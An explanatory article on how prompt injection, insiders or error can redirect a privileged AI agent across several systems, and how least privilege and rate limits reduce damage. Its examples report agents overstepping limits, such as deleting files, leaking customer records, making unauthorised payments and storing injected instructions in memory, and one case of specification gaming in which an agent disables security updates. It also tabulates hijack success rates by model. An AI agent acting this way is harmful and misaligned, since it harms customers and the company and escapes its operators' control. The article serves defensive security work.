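# Autonomy amplification: how one high-privilege AI agent can be turned against many systems, and how capability minimisation and rate limits reduce the damage

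## How AI agents get access to systems and how they can be redirected

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a given goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. While a chatbot can explain how to deal with an overdue invoice, an agent can find the invoice in a mailbox, check it against the purchase order, pay it and write to the supplier.

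That work requires access to the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank, and granting it all at once is often convenient. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. This advice addresses autonomy amplification, the extra harm that results when an agent departs from its intended task and uses its own access and planning to act across several systems.

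### The agent's loop

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, divide an agent into a model, a set of tools and a context. The context is the running text that the model receives as its input. It holds the developer's standing instructions with a list of the available tools, the user's request, and every tool call so far together with its result. The agent then works as follows:

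1. The user states a goal, and the program around the model adds it to the context.
2. The program passes the whole context to the model, which produces either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If the model produces a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the context.
4. The program passes the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

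Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay this week's approved invoices. The model first calls for a mailbox search, which adds the full text of six emails, each from a different outside supplier, to the same context as the manager's request. It then looks up the suppliers in the ledger, and on a later pass it calls the payment tool. The model chooses these steps as it works, whereas a programmer would have written the steps of an ordinary script in advance. The model only produces text that names a function and its arguments, and conventional software executes the call with whatever access that software has.

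The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents start work when a trigger fires, without a human request, and that some create sub-agents for parts of a task. Many agents also keep a long-term memory. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, that this memory lets an attacker plant text that influences the agent long after the agent first reads it.

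### Accounts, keys and tokens

The systems behind these tools do not normally let anonymous callers read mail or move money. They grant rights to principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that holds an authorization and is therefore the unit of accountability. A privilege is a system-enforced right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a certain table or sending mail from a certain address. A credential is what a program presents to show whose privileges it may use.

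Agents commonly get credentials in one of these ways:

- **Service accounts.** An administrator creates an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, assigns it roles, and lets the agent log in under it.
- **API keys.** A service issues a long secret string, and the agent's software sends the string with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that such keys give broad access to a service and do not prove who is using them.
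- **Delegated user tokens.** Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for this, a user logs in at the service and agrees to a list of permissions, the "scope". The service then issues a token that the agent can present on the user's behalf, so the user need not hand over a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, relies on OAuth for delegating rights, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

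People also use cruder arrangements, such as giving an agent their passwords or running it on their own computer under their own login. The agent can then do nearly anything they can.

Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, and Jones and Hardt (2012) specify in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that any party in possession of one can use it. As *How to Count AIs* (2026) summarises the standard, the service that receives the token validates it and its scope, but the exchange does not include the reason for the request. A request to pay 4,000 euros to a given account is identical whether the manager wanted the payment, a line in a supplier's email prompted it, or the model misread a column. Booth and colleagues list "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" among the questions on which they want outside advice.

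Much current work on agent identity addresses the related problem of establishing who made a call. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that when OAuth is applied to agents without changes, the agent either replays the user's own token or carries a broad, permanent key, and both destroy accountability. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) favours "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it. With such a token, an auditor could tell the agent's payments from the manager's own, but the bank still could not tell whether the manager wanted the agent's payments. *AI Identity* also describes token vaults, in which the agent holds only a reference to a credential, so a thief who copies the agent's data gets nothing usable. But an agent that is following the wrong instructions can still use the credential by presenting its reference to the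 vault as usual.

### Privilege and autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent chooses and carries out steps without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the model's capability. The essay grades agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer.

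Autonomy and privilege vary independently. Take an agent with administrator rights over a company's customer database. It could delete every table, but its developer has made the program stop before each command until an engineer approves it. That agent has high privilege and low autonomy. The essay supplies the opposite case: an agent that can reach nothing except a calculator, yet runs all day in the background and processes large volumes of sums with no supervision. (The essay speaks of "agency" where it means the range of things an agent can do. Privilege is narrower, because it depends on what other systems will permit. An agent with an email tool and an expired token has the tool and no privilege.)

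The calculator agent can make ten thousand errors without altering a customer record, and the database agent can do damage only as fast as the engineer approves its actions. But the engineer's approval is a weaker protection than it looks. NIST compares approval requests to the login prompts that attackers send repeatedly until people press "allow" out of habit. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. If the reviewer stops reading the requests, the agent has more autonomy than its designers intended, even though its privileges have not changed.

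### How an agent comes to pursue the wrong aim

A redirected agent pursues an aim its operator did not set. The cause may be something the agent read, a person or component inside the system, or a mistake.

In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker with no access to the agent writes something that the agent later processes, and the agent treats part of it as an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text asking for approval, and the model approves. The same technique can do more damage when the agent has more powerful tools. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that can search the web and run commands on the user's computer. When the user asks for a summary of the news, the search returns a page that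 an attacker has published with a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, and the agent deletes them.

The text need not contain an order to the agent. In another of their cases, the user asks the agent to find and follow a guide to installing a program. The agent finds one in a fake repository and installs the attacker's software. Because the agent did what the user asked, the attack is hard to describe as disobedience and hard to filter out.

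SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database engine separately, so the contents can never be interpreted as a command. Language models have no equivalent. As David C explains, a model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. That text includes both the user's request and the attacker's sentence, and either can change the prediction.

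Developers wrap outside content in delimiters and label each part of the context with a role (system, user, or tool output). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these role boundaries as the intended defence and traces successful attacks to models that mistake low-privilege text for text from a more privileged role. The label is itself input that the model has to interpret. One proposal reviewed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) identifies the same weakness with tool definitions and user instructions, which it says models process as indistinguishable tokens. Training helps models resist, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class training and careful prompting as heuristics that offer no guarantee.

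David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that delimiters and role labels create no hard boundary, but it treats such a boundary as a research goal. The possible routes it lists include data blocks that the model cannot execute and external policy engines that decide which content may authorize an action. The two positions are partly compatible, because a policy engine sits outside the model and would limit what a confused model could do without making it harder to confuse.

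**A malicious or compromised insider** can redirect an agent without using hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks the employee's permissions. The guidance also describes a customer support agent with an unvetted third-party scheduling component, which an attacker takes over. The system checked permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps relying on those old approvals and calls account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

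**Error** can cause harm without an adversary. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they force restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Vague requests can cause the same problem. NIST adds that agents try many ways to reach a goal and that, given broad access, one of these may delete an entire dataset or codebase. Tight permissions do not fully prevent such damage, since an agent looking for a way around them may find and use a forgotten credential.

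### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers described the underlying problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates a user's code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

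SYSX also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the bills. The compiler had used its own right on behalf of a user who had no right to access the file.

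Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing the billing file by name would not be enough, because SYSX contains other sensitive files and will contain more. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody granted the compiler its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write.

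His remedy was the capability, in the technical sense of an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a ticket for it.

An agent that holds a company's service account and reads email from strangers is in a similar position to the compiler in the confused deputy problem. The compiler's author knew which authority each write should use and could have specified it in the code, but an agent's model makes that choice at every step, after reading text that may come from an attacker. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

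If nobody can rule out the confusion, system designers can still limit the deputy's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, which holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Tymshare's compiler needed to write only the statistics file in SYSX, but it had a licence for the whole directory. If the licence had covered only that file, the billing records would have survived. A mischievous user could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics, so least privilege would have reduced the loss without removing the confusion.

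Kim and colleagues observe that by default an agent operates as a single principal with full access to all its tools and data, and can call any tool at any time, even after reading an attacker's text. Capability minimisation applies the 1975 principle of least privilege to agents by removing any access the current task does not need. An engineer could have listed the compiler's needs from its code, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege for a program whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

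## What autonomy amplification is and how it works across systems

An incident counts as a case of autonomy amplification if four conditions hold:

1. An attacker or an error has redirected the agent.
2. The agent already holds every privilege it uses. It breaks no access control and steals no password along the way.
3. Those privileges span several systems. A system here is a service that keeps its own data and has its own rules about who may do what, such as a mail server or a payment service.
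4. The agent plans the steps itself. An attacker may suggest some of them, but the agent works out which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments.

The second condition concerns what an agent can actually do, which may differ from what the name of a permission setting suggests. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a credentials file, and worked out who could bring about each one under different settings of three coding agents. One of these agents, OpenCode, has a "Plan" mode that blocks the ordinary file editor but leaves the command line open, and the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes as in its "Build" mode.

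To measure the extra harm, compare what the attacker does through the agent with what they could have done using only their own access:

amplification = *H*(agent) − *H*(own)

Someone who can email a company but has no account there has an *H*(own) close to zero, so nearly all of the harm counts. A malicious tool supplier may be in the same position. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a tool with no access to files or email can carry hidden instructions that lead the model to call other tools that have this access. Insiders have a higher *H*(own). In *Conflux* (2026), a proposal for controlling what shared agents may do, a user called Ben can perform many actions himself and tries to launder one more through the agent, and only that one adds to the harm.

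When the cause is an error, there is no attacker to compare with, so the natural baseline is the harm the same mistake would have done if the model had no tools. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test tasks that involve such errors. In one, an agent legitimately reads credentials from configuration files to debug a database connection, and they stay in its context. When the user later asks for a document listing the database host and API address, the agent copies the live credentials into it. A chatbot without access to the configuration files could not have leaked the credentials.

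"Autonomy amplification" is not a standard term. The closest published one is "authority amplification via tools", which *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists among six basic weaknesses of agents. It means that tools give a model powers far beyond producing text, so a small deviation in its instructions can cause a large action, such as making a transaction or executing code. That term is broader because it covers an agent with a single tool on a single system and does not require the agent to plan anything. Engineers also use the term "blast radius" for the set of systems, data and operations that one compromised component can affect. An agent has a blast radius as soon as it is deployed, but amplification occurs only when something redirects the agent.

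### One planted instruction in five systems

A hypothetical retailer runs much of its back office through one operations agent. The agent has access to a database of 2 million customer records, the company's email, its file store, the console that controls its cloud servers, and its payment system. It can perform 10 operations a second in total. An operation is one tool call, such as a query, message, settings change or payment. The agent works through incoming mail around the clock and does not wait for approval.

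An attacker with only an email address writes to a company's accounts department. The message looks like a supplier's question about an invoice. Further down, in white text on a white background, the attacker adds that the company's auditors need a list of its largest customers with their contracts, and that the supplier's bank details have changed.

The agent opens the message during a routine inbox check, then searches the customer database for the table that holds order values and sorts it. Next, it looks for those customers' contracts in the file store. The attacker did not know the table's name or where the company kept its contracts.

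Next the agent **combines** the database results with the contracts and old email threads into one file that lists the largest customers, what they pay and when their contracts run out. No single system contained that list. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) compare this with an old problem in statistical databases, where a series of permitted queries can reveal a protected fact. They argue that agents make it worse because developers build them to bring sources together. Restricting each tool separately does not solve the problem. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, also lists attacks that assemble harmless fragments into something sensitive and then send it out.

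The finished file is too large to email, so the agent uses the cloud console to put it in a storage folder and makes the folder public. It also enters the supplier's new bank details in the payment system. In an ordinary week, the agent might make both kinds of change for good reasons.

The agent can now send the link to the supposed auditors, and in the next payment run it transfers the supplier's money to the attacker. Combining reading and sending is dangerous even without the other three systems. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) reports a test on an agent called Hermes that had one add-on for reading Outlook mail and another for sending email to anyone. A phishing message posing as a business partner's request led the agent to email contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending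 add-on and repeated the attack, the agent refused and nothing left the mailbox. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar path to an unauthorised payment. A user asks only for a summary of some invoices, but the agent passes a request it found in one message to a finance sub-agent and drops the read-only restriction. The payment service makes the payment because it receives a valid credential.

Finally, the attack can **persist**. The retailer's agent writes in its long-term memory that the auditors receive an updated list every month, and a month later it sends one without any new message from the attacker. *ASTELD* (2026) describes this danger in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's computer with full system privileges. An injected instruction can alter OpenClaw's memory files, and the malicious behaviour then survives a restart.

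*ASTELD* also identifies three features that make such an agent exploitable: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on outside services. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The retailer's agent has all three, and would still have them if it lost access to the cloud console and the payment system. Access to those two systems lets an attack that would otherwise only leak data also make a folder public and steal a payment.

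### What planning and speed each add

Because the agent can plan, the attacker has much less work to do. A thief who had stolen the retailer's passwords would still need to learn how five unfamiliar systems fit together, but the author of the email only has to describe a result. The agent also connects the systems. The database administrator may have had good reasons to let it read customer records, and the mail administrator to let it write to strangers, but with both permissions the agent can move the records from the database to the mail server. Zhang and colleagues call such sequences unsafe action chains, because each action may look harmless on its own. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten combinations of capabilities that a set of agent add-ons should never have between them, including private-data access together with outside communication.

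The Hermes test provides better evidence of dangerous combinations than of clever planning by the agent. The attacker knew which add-ons the agent had and told it which one to use, so the agent had little to work out.

Planning is also more dangerous when the agent can finish the plan alone. Chen and colleagues examined this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In two modes that involve approval, Codex could reach 597 of the 599 outcomes on their list, but 279 of those needed a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model. The "Full Access" mode added only two outcomes, but it removed the need for a second participant everywhere, which raised the share of outcomes the agent could reach by itself from 53% to 100%. An attacker who wants to redirect Codex in that mode needs to deceive only one model. The measure counts all outcomes as equally serious and doesn't account for how often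 a reviewer would refuse, so approval could protect much less than a reader might infer from these figures.

Speed increases how much the agent can do before somebody stops it, although it does not let the agent reach anything new. At 10 operations a second, the retailer's agent can perform 36,000 operations an hour, while a clerk who needs 20 seconds for each would manage 180. If the response time, measured from the first harmful operation until someone detects and stops the agent, is T seconds, the agent can carry out up to 10T operations in that time.

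An agent's speed matters more for some types of harm than others. A single transfer to the attacker's account takes one operation, so a slow agent could do it too. Copying the customer database could take many more. At 10 queries per second and one record per query, copying 2 million records would take about 56 hours, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing. If each query returns 1,000 records, the agent needs 2,000 queries and finishes in a little over three minutes.

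### How it differs from related risks

**Privilege escalation** traditionally means gaining a right that the system had withheld, which the retailer's agent never does. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two classic forms. In vertical escalation, a user with few rights exploits a software flaw to become an administrator, and in horizontal escalation they get into another user's files.

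But Ji and colleagues then use the term more broadly for agents, counting any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent as an escalation. By this definition, the retailer's agent commits dozens of escalations. An agent that performs one unwanted action on one device, such as opening a front door for a guest in their smart-home example, also commits an escalation. The definition therefore includes much that is not autonomy amplification. However, their threat model is narrower in one respect, since it assumes that agents exceed the minimum only when an adversary prompts them, which leaves out errors.

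In **lateral movement**, an intruder moves from one machine or account to the next, usually by collecting new credentials on the way. A redirected agent doesn't need to move, because its operator has already connected it to every system it uses. A real incident can include both. If the retailer's agent found a forgotten administrator password in the file store and logged in with it, everything it did with that password would fall outside the second condition.

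**Excessive agency** is the term that security teams are most likely to know. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of ten risks from an open-source security community, defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP gives three root causes:

- Excessive functionality, as when a developer wants an agent to read documents but installs an extension that can also delete them.
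- Excessive permissions, as when an extension that only reads a database logs in with an identity that may also change it.
- Excessive autonomy, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

OWASP illustrates all three with a personal assistant that summarises email. Its plugin can also send messages, so a malicious email can trick the assistant into searching the inbox and forwarding what it finds. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, by using a read-only login or by making the user press "send".

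Excessive agency is a design fault that exists before anything goes wrong. Autonomy amplification is the extra harm when something does go wrong. The two don't always occur together. OWASP's assistant clearly has excessive agency, but it misuses only a mailbox and so fails the third condition. The retailer's agent might need all five of its systems for its daily work, in which case it has no surplus functions or permissions to remove. OWASP would presumably still object that the agent makes payments without approval.

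Excessive agency was sixth in OWASP's 2025 list. OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition that tests experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, puts excessive agency third in the new edition.

**Failures that spread between agents** involve a group, whereas autonomy amplification needs only one agent. Zhang and colleagues describe malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent like an infection, and argue that fixing single agents cannot remove such risks. Xu and colleagues add that sometimes no individual agent's behaviour accounts for the result. Sub-agents complicate the distinction between group and single-agent failures. Chen and colleagues find that when Codex creates a sub-agent, it has the same authority as its parent and can use that authority independently, so it adds another way to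 do damage and no extra check. It makes sense to count a parent and such sub-agents as one agent.

Attacks run with the attacker's own agent also use planning and speed. Xu and colleagues discuss them under the use of agents in cybersecurity, separately from attacks on agents, and mention fully automated attack chains. The attacker's agent works as its operator intends, but it starts with only the attacker's privileges. It therefore has to break into the retailer's systems, while a redirected operations agent already has access to them.

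### Hard cases

An agent that can read ten systems but cannot alter any of them can meet all four conditions. Because it cannot delete records or move money, the main harm is disclosure, which requires a way to send data out. Read access sometimes provides one. An agent that may fetch web pages can encode data in the address it requests, a technique that *MCP-38* lists among its examples. If the agent has no such outlet and only authorized users see its answers, the amplification is close to zero even though it can read all ten systems.

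An agent with full control of only one system fails the third condition, however much damage it does. For example, the retailer's agent could delete 2 million records with access only to the customer database. The definition covers incidents in which the harm depends on connections between systems, because an administrator who checks one system at a time would miss part of the danger. The cloud console is a borderline case because it has a single login but usually controls servers, storage and user accounts that each have their own access rules. It is more sensible to count these separately.

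A human administrator who falls for a fraudulent email would fit the definition if it didn't specify an "agent", because the administrator pursues somebody else's aim, has valid access to many systems and can plan. ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat* makes the same comparison, describing an agent with an employee's permissions as a privileged insider. Speed is a more reliable difference between the two than suspicion, because an administrator might become suspicious after several strange requests, but a model might also refuse them.

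The last case is a fixed script that logs in to the same five systems with the same credentials. Every night it reads new invoices, updates the ledger, files the documents and pays what is due. It meets the second and third conditions but does not plan. If the attacker sends it the email with the hidden text, the script extracts an invoice number and ignores the rest. A forged invoice might cause a bad payment, and a programming flaw might let an attacker do more. But no ordinary email will make the script compile a list of customers, because it has no step for doing so.

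### Whether the risk is new

Security writers disagree about whether agents have created a new risk or have only exposed an old one. The argument that the risk is new runs as follows:

1. Companies connect a single agent to several systems and let it act without approval.
2. Outsiders can put text in front of the agent, and no training or prompting technique guarantees that it will not follow that text.
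3. From such text, the agent can plan and carry out a series of permitted operations across the systems.
4. No earlier kind of software had all of these properties at once.
5. Deploying an agent therefore gives outsiders a route to harm that did not exist before.

There is some support for the claim about approval. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, although that figure doesn't measure how much the agents can reach. The argument depends mainly on the claim about earlier software. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, call the risks "qualitatively novel" and defend this by comparing traditional AI, language models on their own, and agents. Traditional AI has minimal access to resources and a language model has none, whereas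 an agent may control data, money and other services. But access and planning increase together in this comparison, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible for the added risk. People who think agents have merely inherited the problem would say it is the access.

Their reply has its own premises:

1. A redirected agent can do only what its privileges allow.
2. Companies had already granted those privileges, often too generously, to employees and programs.
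3. A deceived employee, or a thief with a stolen password, could already have used them to do the same harm.
4. The agent has therefore inherited an old fault, and the remedy is to correct the permissions.

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. The premise about existing privileges has good support. ISACA and Borah, in *Shadow AI Agents*, observe that agents often run with the permissions of the employee behind them. Proofpoint, a security vendor, says years of sharing files for convenience have left companies with permissions that few of them have fully assessed.

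Yet Proofpoint also says that an agent often has more effective authority than a company would give a person doing the same task, because it can act through service accounts and chains of connected services. If that is right, some of the agent's access is not inherited. At the retailer, perhaps one employee could query the customer database, another could change cloud settings and a third could make payments. The company first combined these privileges when it set up the agent.

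Replacing the fixed script with an agent that uses the same credentials adds planning but leaves access unchanged, so any added danger doesn't come from the permissions alone. The change gives outsiders another way to use those permissions. They could already do so by stealing a credential, finding a flaw in the code or deceiving an employee, and now they can also try sending an email that the agent will read. The script may well have had permissions it never used, which did no harm as long as its code and credentials were safe. An agent could use any of them in response to something it reads.

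This comparison supports the claim that agents open a new route to harm, but it does not show that the resulting harm is new. The inheritance argument is stronger on that point, because a thief who steals the script's credentials can do the planning personally and cause every kind of damage that the agent could. The route also has a precedent in the deceived administrator, since fraudsters have long used email to exploit other people's privileges. Agents add the script's speed to this kind of fraud and can handle thousands of messages a day without a break.

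Surapani and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They accept that none of the security principles involved is new, but argue that agents combine conditions that existing mechanisms have dealt with only separately. They also argue that the severity of an injection depends on how much authority the agent has when it is compromised, not on how sophisticated the prompt is. That supports the remedy Cosgrove's side recommends, even if its diagnosis is incomplete, because cutting the agent's permissions would reduce the damage from both a planted email and a stolen credential. In *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, RK (2026) does regard this as a different category of risk, but places the weakness in the workflow around the model, which is also where a company sets permissions.

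## What experiments and incidents show

Researchers have attacked real agents of the kind that would query the retailer's customer database in the hypothetical example. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,075 tests on data agents, which answer business questions by writing and running database queries and short programs.

### The design of the experiment

An analyst might ask a data agent to find anomalies in last quarter's sales. The agent plans queries in SQL, the usual database language, runs Python code on the results, reads relevant files and returns a chart or short report. Wang and colleagues studied four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational analytics agent in Google's BigQuery.

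The researchers assumed two kinds of attacker. One is an outsider, such as a supplier, whose data the company loads into its systems. The other is a malicious employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, who types prompts to the agent. Neither can change the model, the agent's code, the security policies or the database software, so every attack has to arrive as data or a prompt. In many of the attacks, the outsider plants text that an innocent analyst later triggers with an ordinary question.

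Each attack has one of three goals:

- **Hijack** attacks make the agent take unauthorised actions or release protected data. Any unauthorised effect counts as a success.
- **Mislead** attacks make the agent report a false figure. They succeed if the answer falls within 10% of the attacker's target.
- **Drain** attacks waste computing resources. They succeed if a request uses more than five times the tokens or the time of a normal one on the same database.

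Six of the 14 techniques are hijack attacks, which are the most directly relevant to autonomy amplification. In two, the attacker plants SQL or program code in a field such as a table cell, and the agent copies it into the next command it runs. In a third, the attacker sends a long series of harmless requests after the security policy until the agent stops applying it. A fourth plants a false statement about who the user is or what they may see. The remaining two extract protected data through several queries, each of which the policy permits.

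For each technique, a language model wrote five attack templates and adapted each to five databases, using their real table and column names. This gave 25 payloads per technique and 350 in all. The researchers fixed the payloads before running any of them, so they could not tune the attacks to the systems. Five systems received all 350. BigQuery received 275, because its agent supports only SQL and three of the techniques need more than that. Three further runs on DB-GPT, each with a different model, bring the total to 3,075.

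### One database account for every user

Several of the attacks exploit a common setup in which the data agent logs in to the database through a single shared account, regardless of which user is asking. That account can usually read far more than most users can.

Suppose a junior analyst isn't allowed to read taxpayer_pii, a table of personal tax records. If she queries it under her own login, the database refuses. She then asks the agent for a data dictionary, a guide to what each tax table contains, with a few sample rows from each. The agent reads taxpayer_pii through its shared account and includes people's records in its answer. The database can't apply her restrictions because the query comes from the shared account.

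The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user had to learn the name of the billing file, but the analyst has an easier task because she can ask for "every tax table" and leave the agent to find them.

### How far the hijacks spread

To measure how far a successful hijack spreads, Wang and colleagues use a five-level scale, which they call blast radius (BR). They assigned each attack the highest level that any of its unauthorised effects reached. The results for two of the open-source systems, each with 150 hijack cases, were as follows:

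| Level | Extent of the effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | None; the attack fails | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BR1 | The current response only | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| BR2 | Later turns of the session, through a changed plan or memory | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| BR3 | The container or sandbox in which the agent runs | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network, or files outside the permitted workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% |

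The other two open-source systems, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA, also reached BR4, with shares of 2.7% and 4.7%. At that level, the attacker's code could schedule a job on the host that repeated the attacker's chosen action without further prompts.

DB-GPT was the easiest of the four systems to hijack, but none of its 150 cases reached the host. It runs generated code inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Seventeen cases reached the container but went no further. These are probably the planted-code attacks that succeeded on DB-GPT, which also numbered 17. In the other three systems, every case that got beyond the session reached the host. DeepAnalyze, for instance, runs generated code inside its own process, with no sandbox.

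DataInterpreter blocked about three quarters of the hijacks, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to limited functionality rather than good security. The agent often failed to connect to the database, so the planted text never reached it. When it did connect, it had the highest rate of host-level effects in the study. A company that repaired the agent would probably see its risk rise.

The BR scale is also narrower than blast radius in the usual sense, because it measures only how deep into the computer an effect goes. If an agent prints a whole table of tax records in one answer and changes nothing else, the effect would be BR1, while a stray file written outside the workspace would be BR4. For a company worried about its customers' data, printing the records may well be worse, and a container does not prevent it.

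### Commercial services and other models

Databricks resisted hijacking far better than any open-source system. Five of the six hijack techniques failed every time, and the sixth succeeded once in 25 attempts. In many of the failed attempts, the agent cited the policy it had to follow, so Wang and colleagues recommend that developers keep policy instructions in the context throughout a session. BigQuery was weaker than Databricks, and 18 of the 125 hijack payloads it could run succeeded.

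Planted claims of broader access succeeded in 24% to 56% of attempts on the open-source systems and never on the two commercial ones. The policy instructions may not be the only reason. Databricks also uses a separate permission system, Unity Catalog, to limit what its agent can reach. The researchers could not inspect the internals of either service, so the result could come from a well-instructed model or from a database that enforces the user's actual permissions even when the model accepts a false claim.

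Neither service did well against the other two goals. When the attackers planted a false rule in a document that contradicted the database, Databricks gave the attackers' figure in 80% of cases and BigQuery in 84%. About three quarters of the requests meant to send an agent down many worthless lines of investigation also succeeded against Databricks. The most extreme drain results came from LAMBDA, where one technique made running time 46 times as long on average. In one case the agent tried to match every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another, and it stopped responding for half an hour because LAMBDA cannot cancel a query.

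A company might hope to solve the problem by buying a better model. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept DB-GPT's software and container the same and replaced only the model. The hijack success rates were:

| Hijack technique | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted SQL | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| Planted program code | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% |
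| Policy buried by a long session | 12% | 12% | 28% | 44% |
| False claim of access | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% |
| Permitted queries chosen by the attacker | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Permitted queries chosen by the agent | 8% | 8% | 4% | 40% |
| **All six together** | 21% | 21% | 23% | 41% |

Replacing DeepSeek, the original model, with any of the others roughly halved the number of successful hijacks. The researchers' summary, that a new model redistributes the risk, slightly understates this improvement. But the three replacements had almost the same total with different mixes of successful attacks. Claude never accepted a false claim of access, yet it ran planted code three times as often as GPT-5.2 did. Both were twice as likely as DeepSeek to run planted SQL. An attacker who knew which model a company used could choose the technique that worked best against it, and would then succeed at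 a rate closer to the highest figure in that model's column than to the total at the bottom.

These percentages are rough, since each technique had only 25 payloads and a single success moves the figure by four points. The study also covers only a few models from the leading companies, all older than the Claude Opus 5 in one of the incidents below, and newer models may resist better. The open-source tests used SQLite, a simple database engine with no user accounts, so the shared-account attacks on those systems presumably tested whether an agent would obey a written policy that no permissions enforced.

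The most important limit for studying autonomy amplification is that each test involved only one data agent and its data, with no mail server to send the records to and no payment system to abuse. The experiment shows how often planted text or a crafty prompt can redirect an agent, and how deep into the machine the effects go, but it cannot show how much more damage is possible when the same agent is also connected to four other systems.

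### Deletions by coding agents

In the best-documented cases of real damage, a coding agent destroyed data without any attacker.

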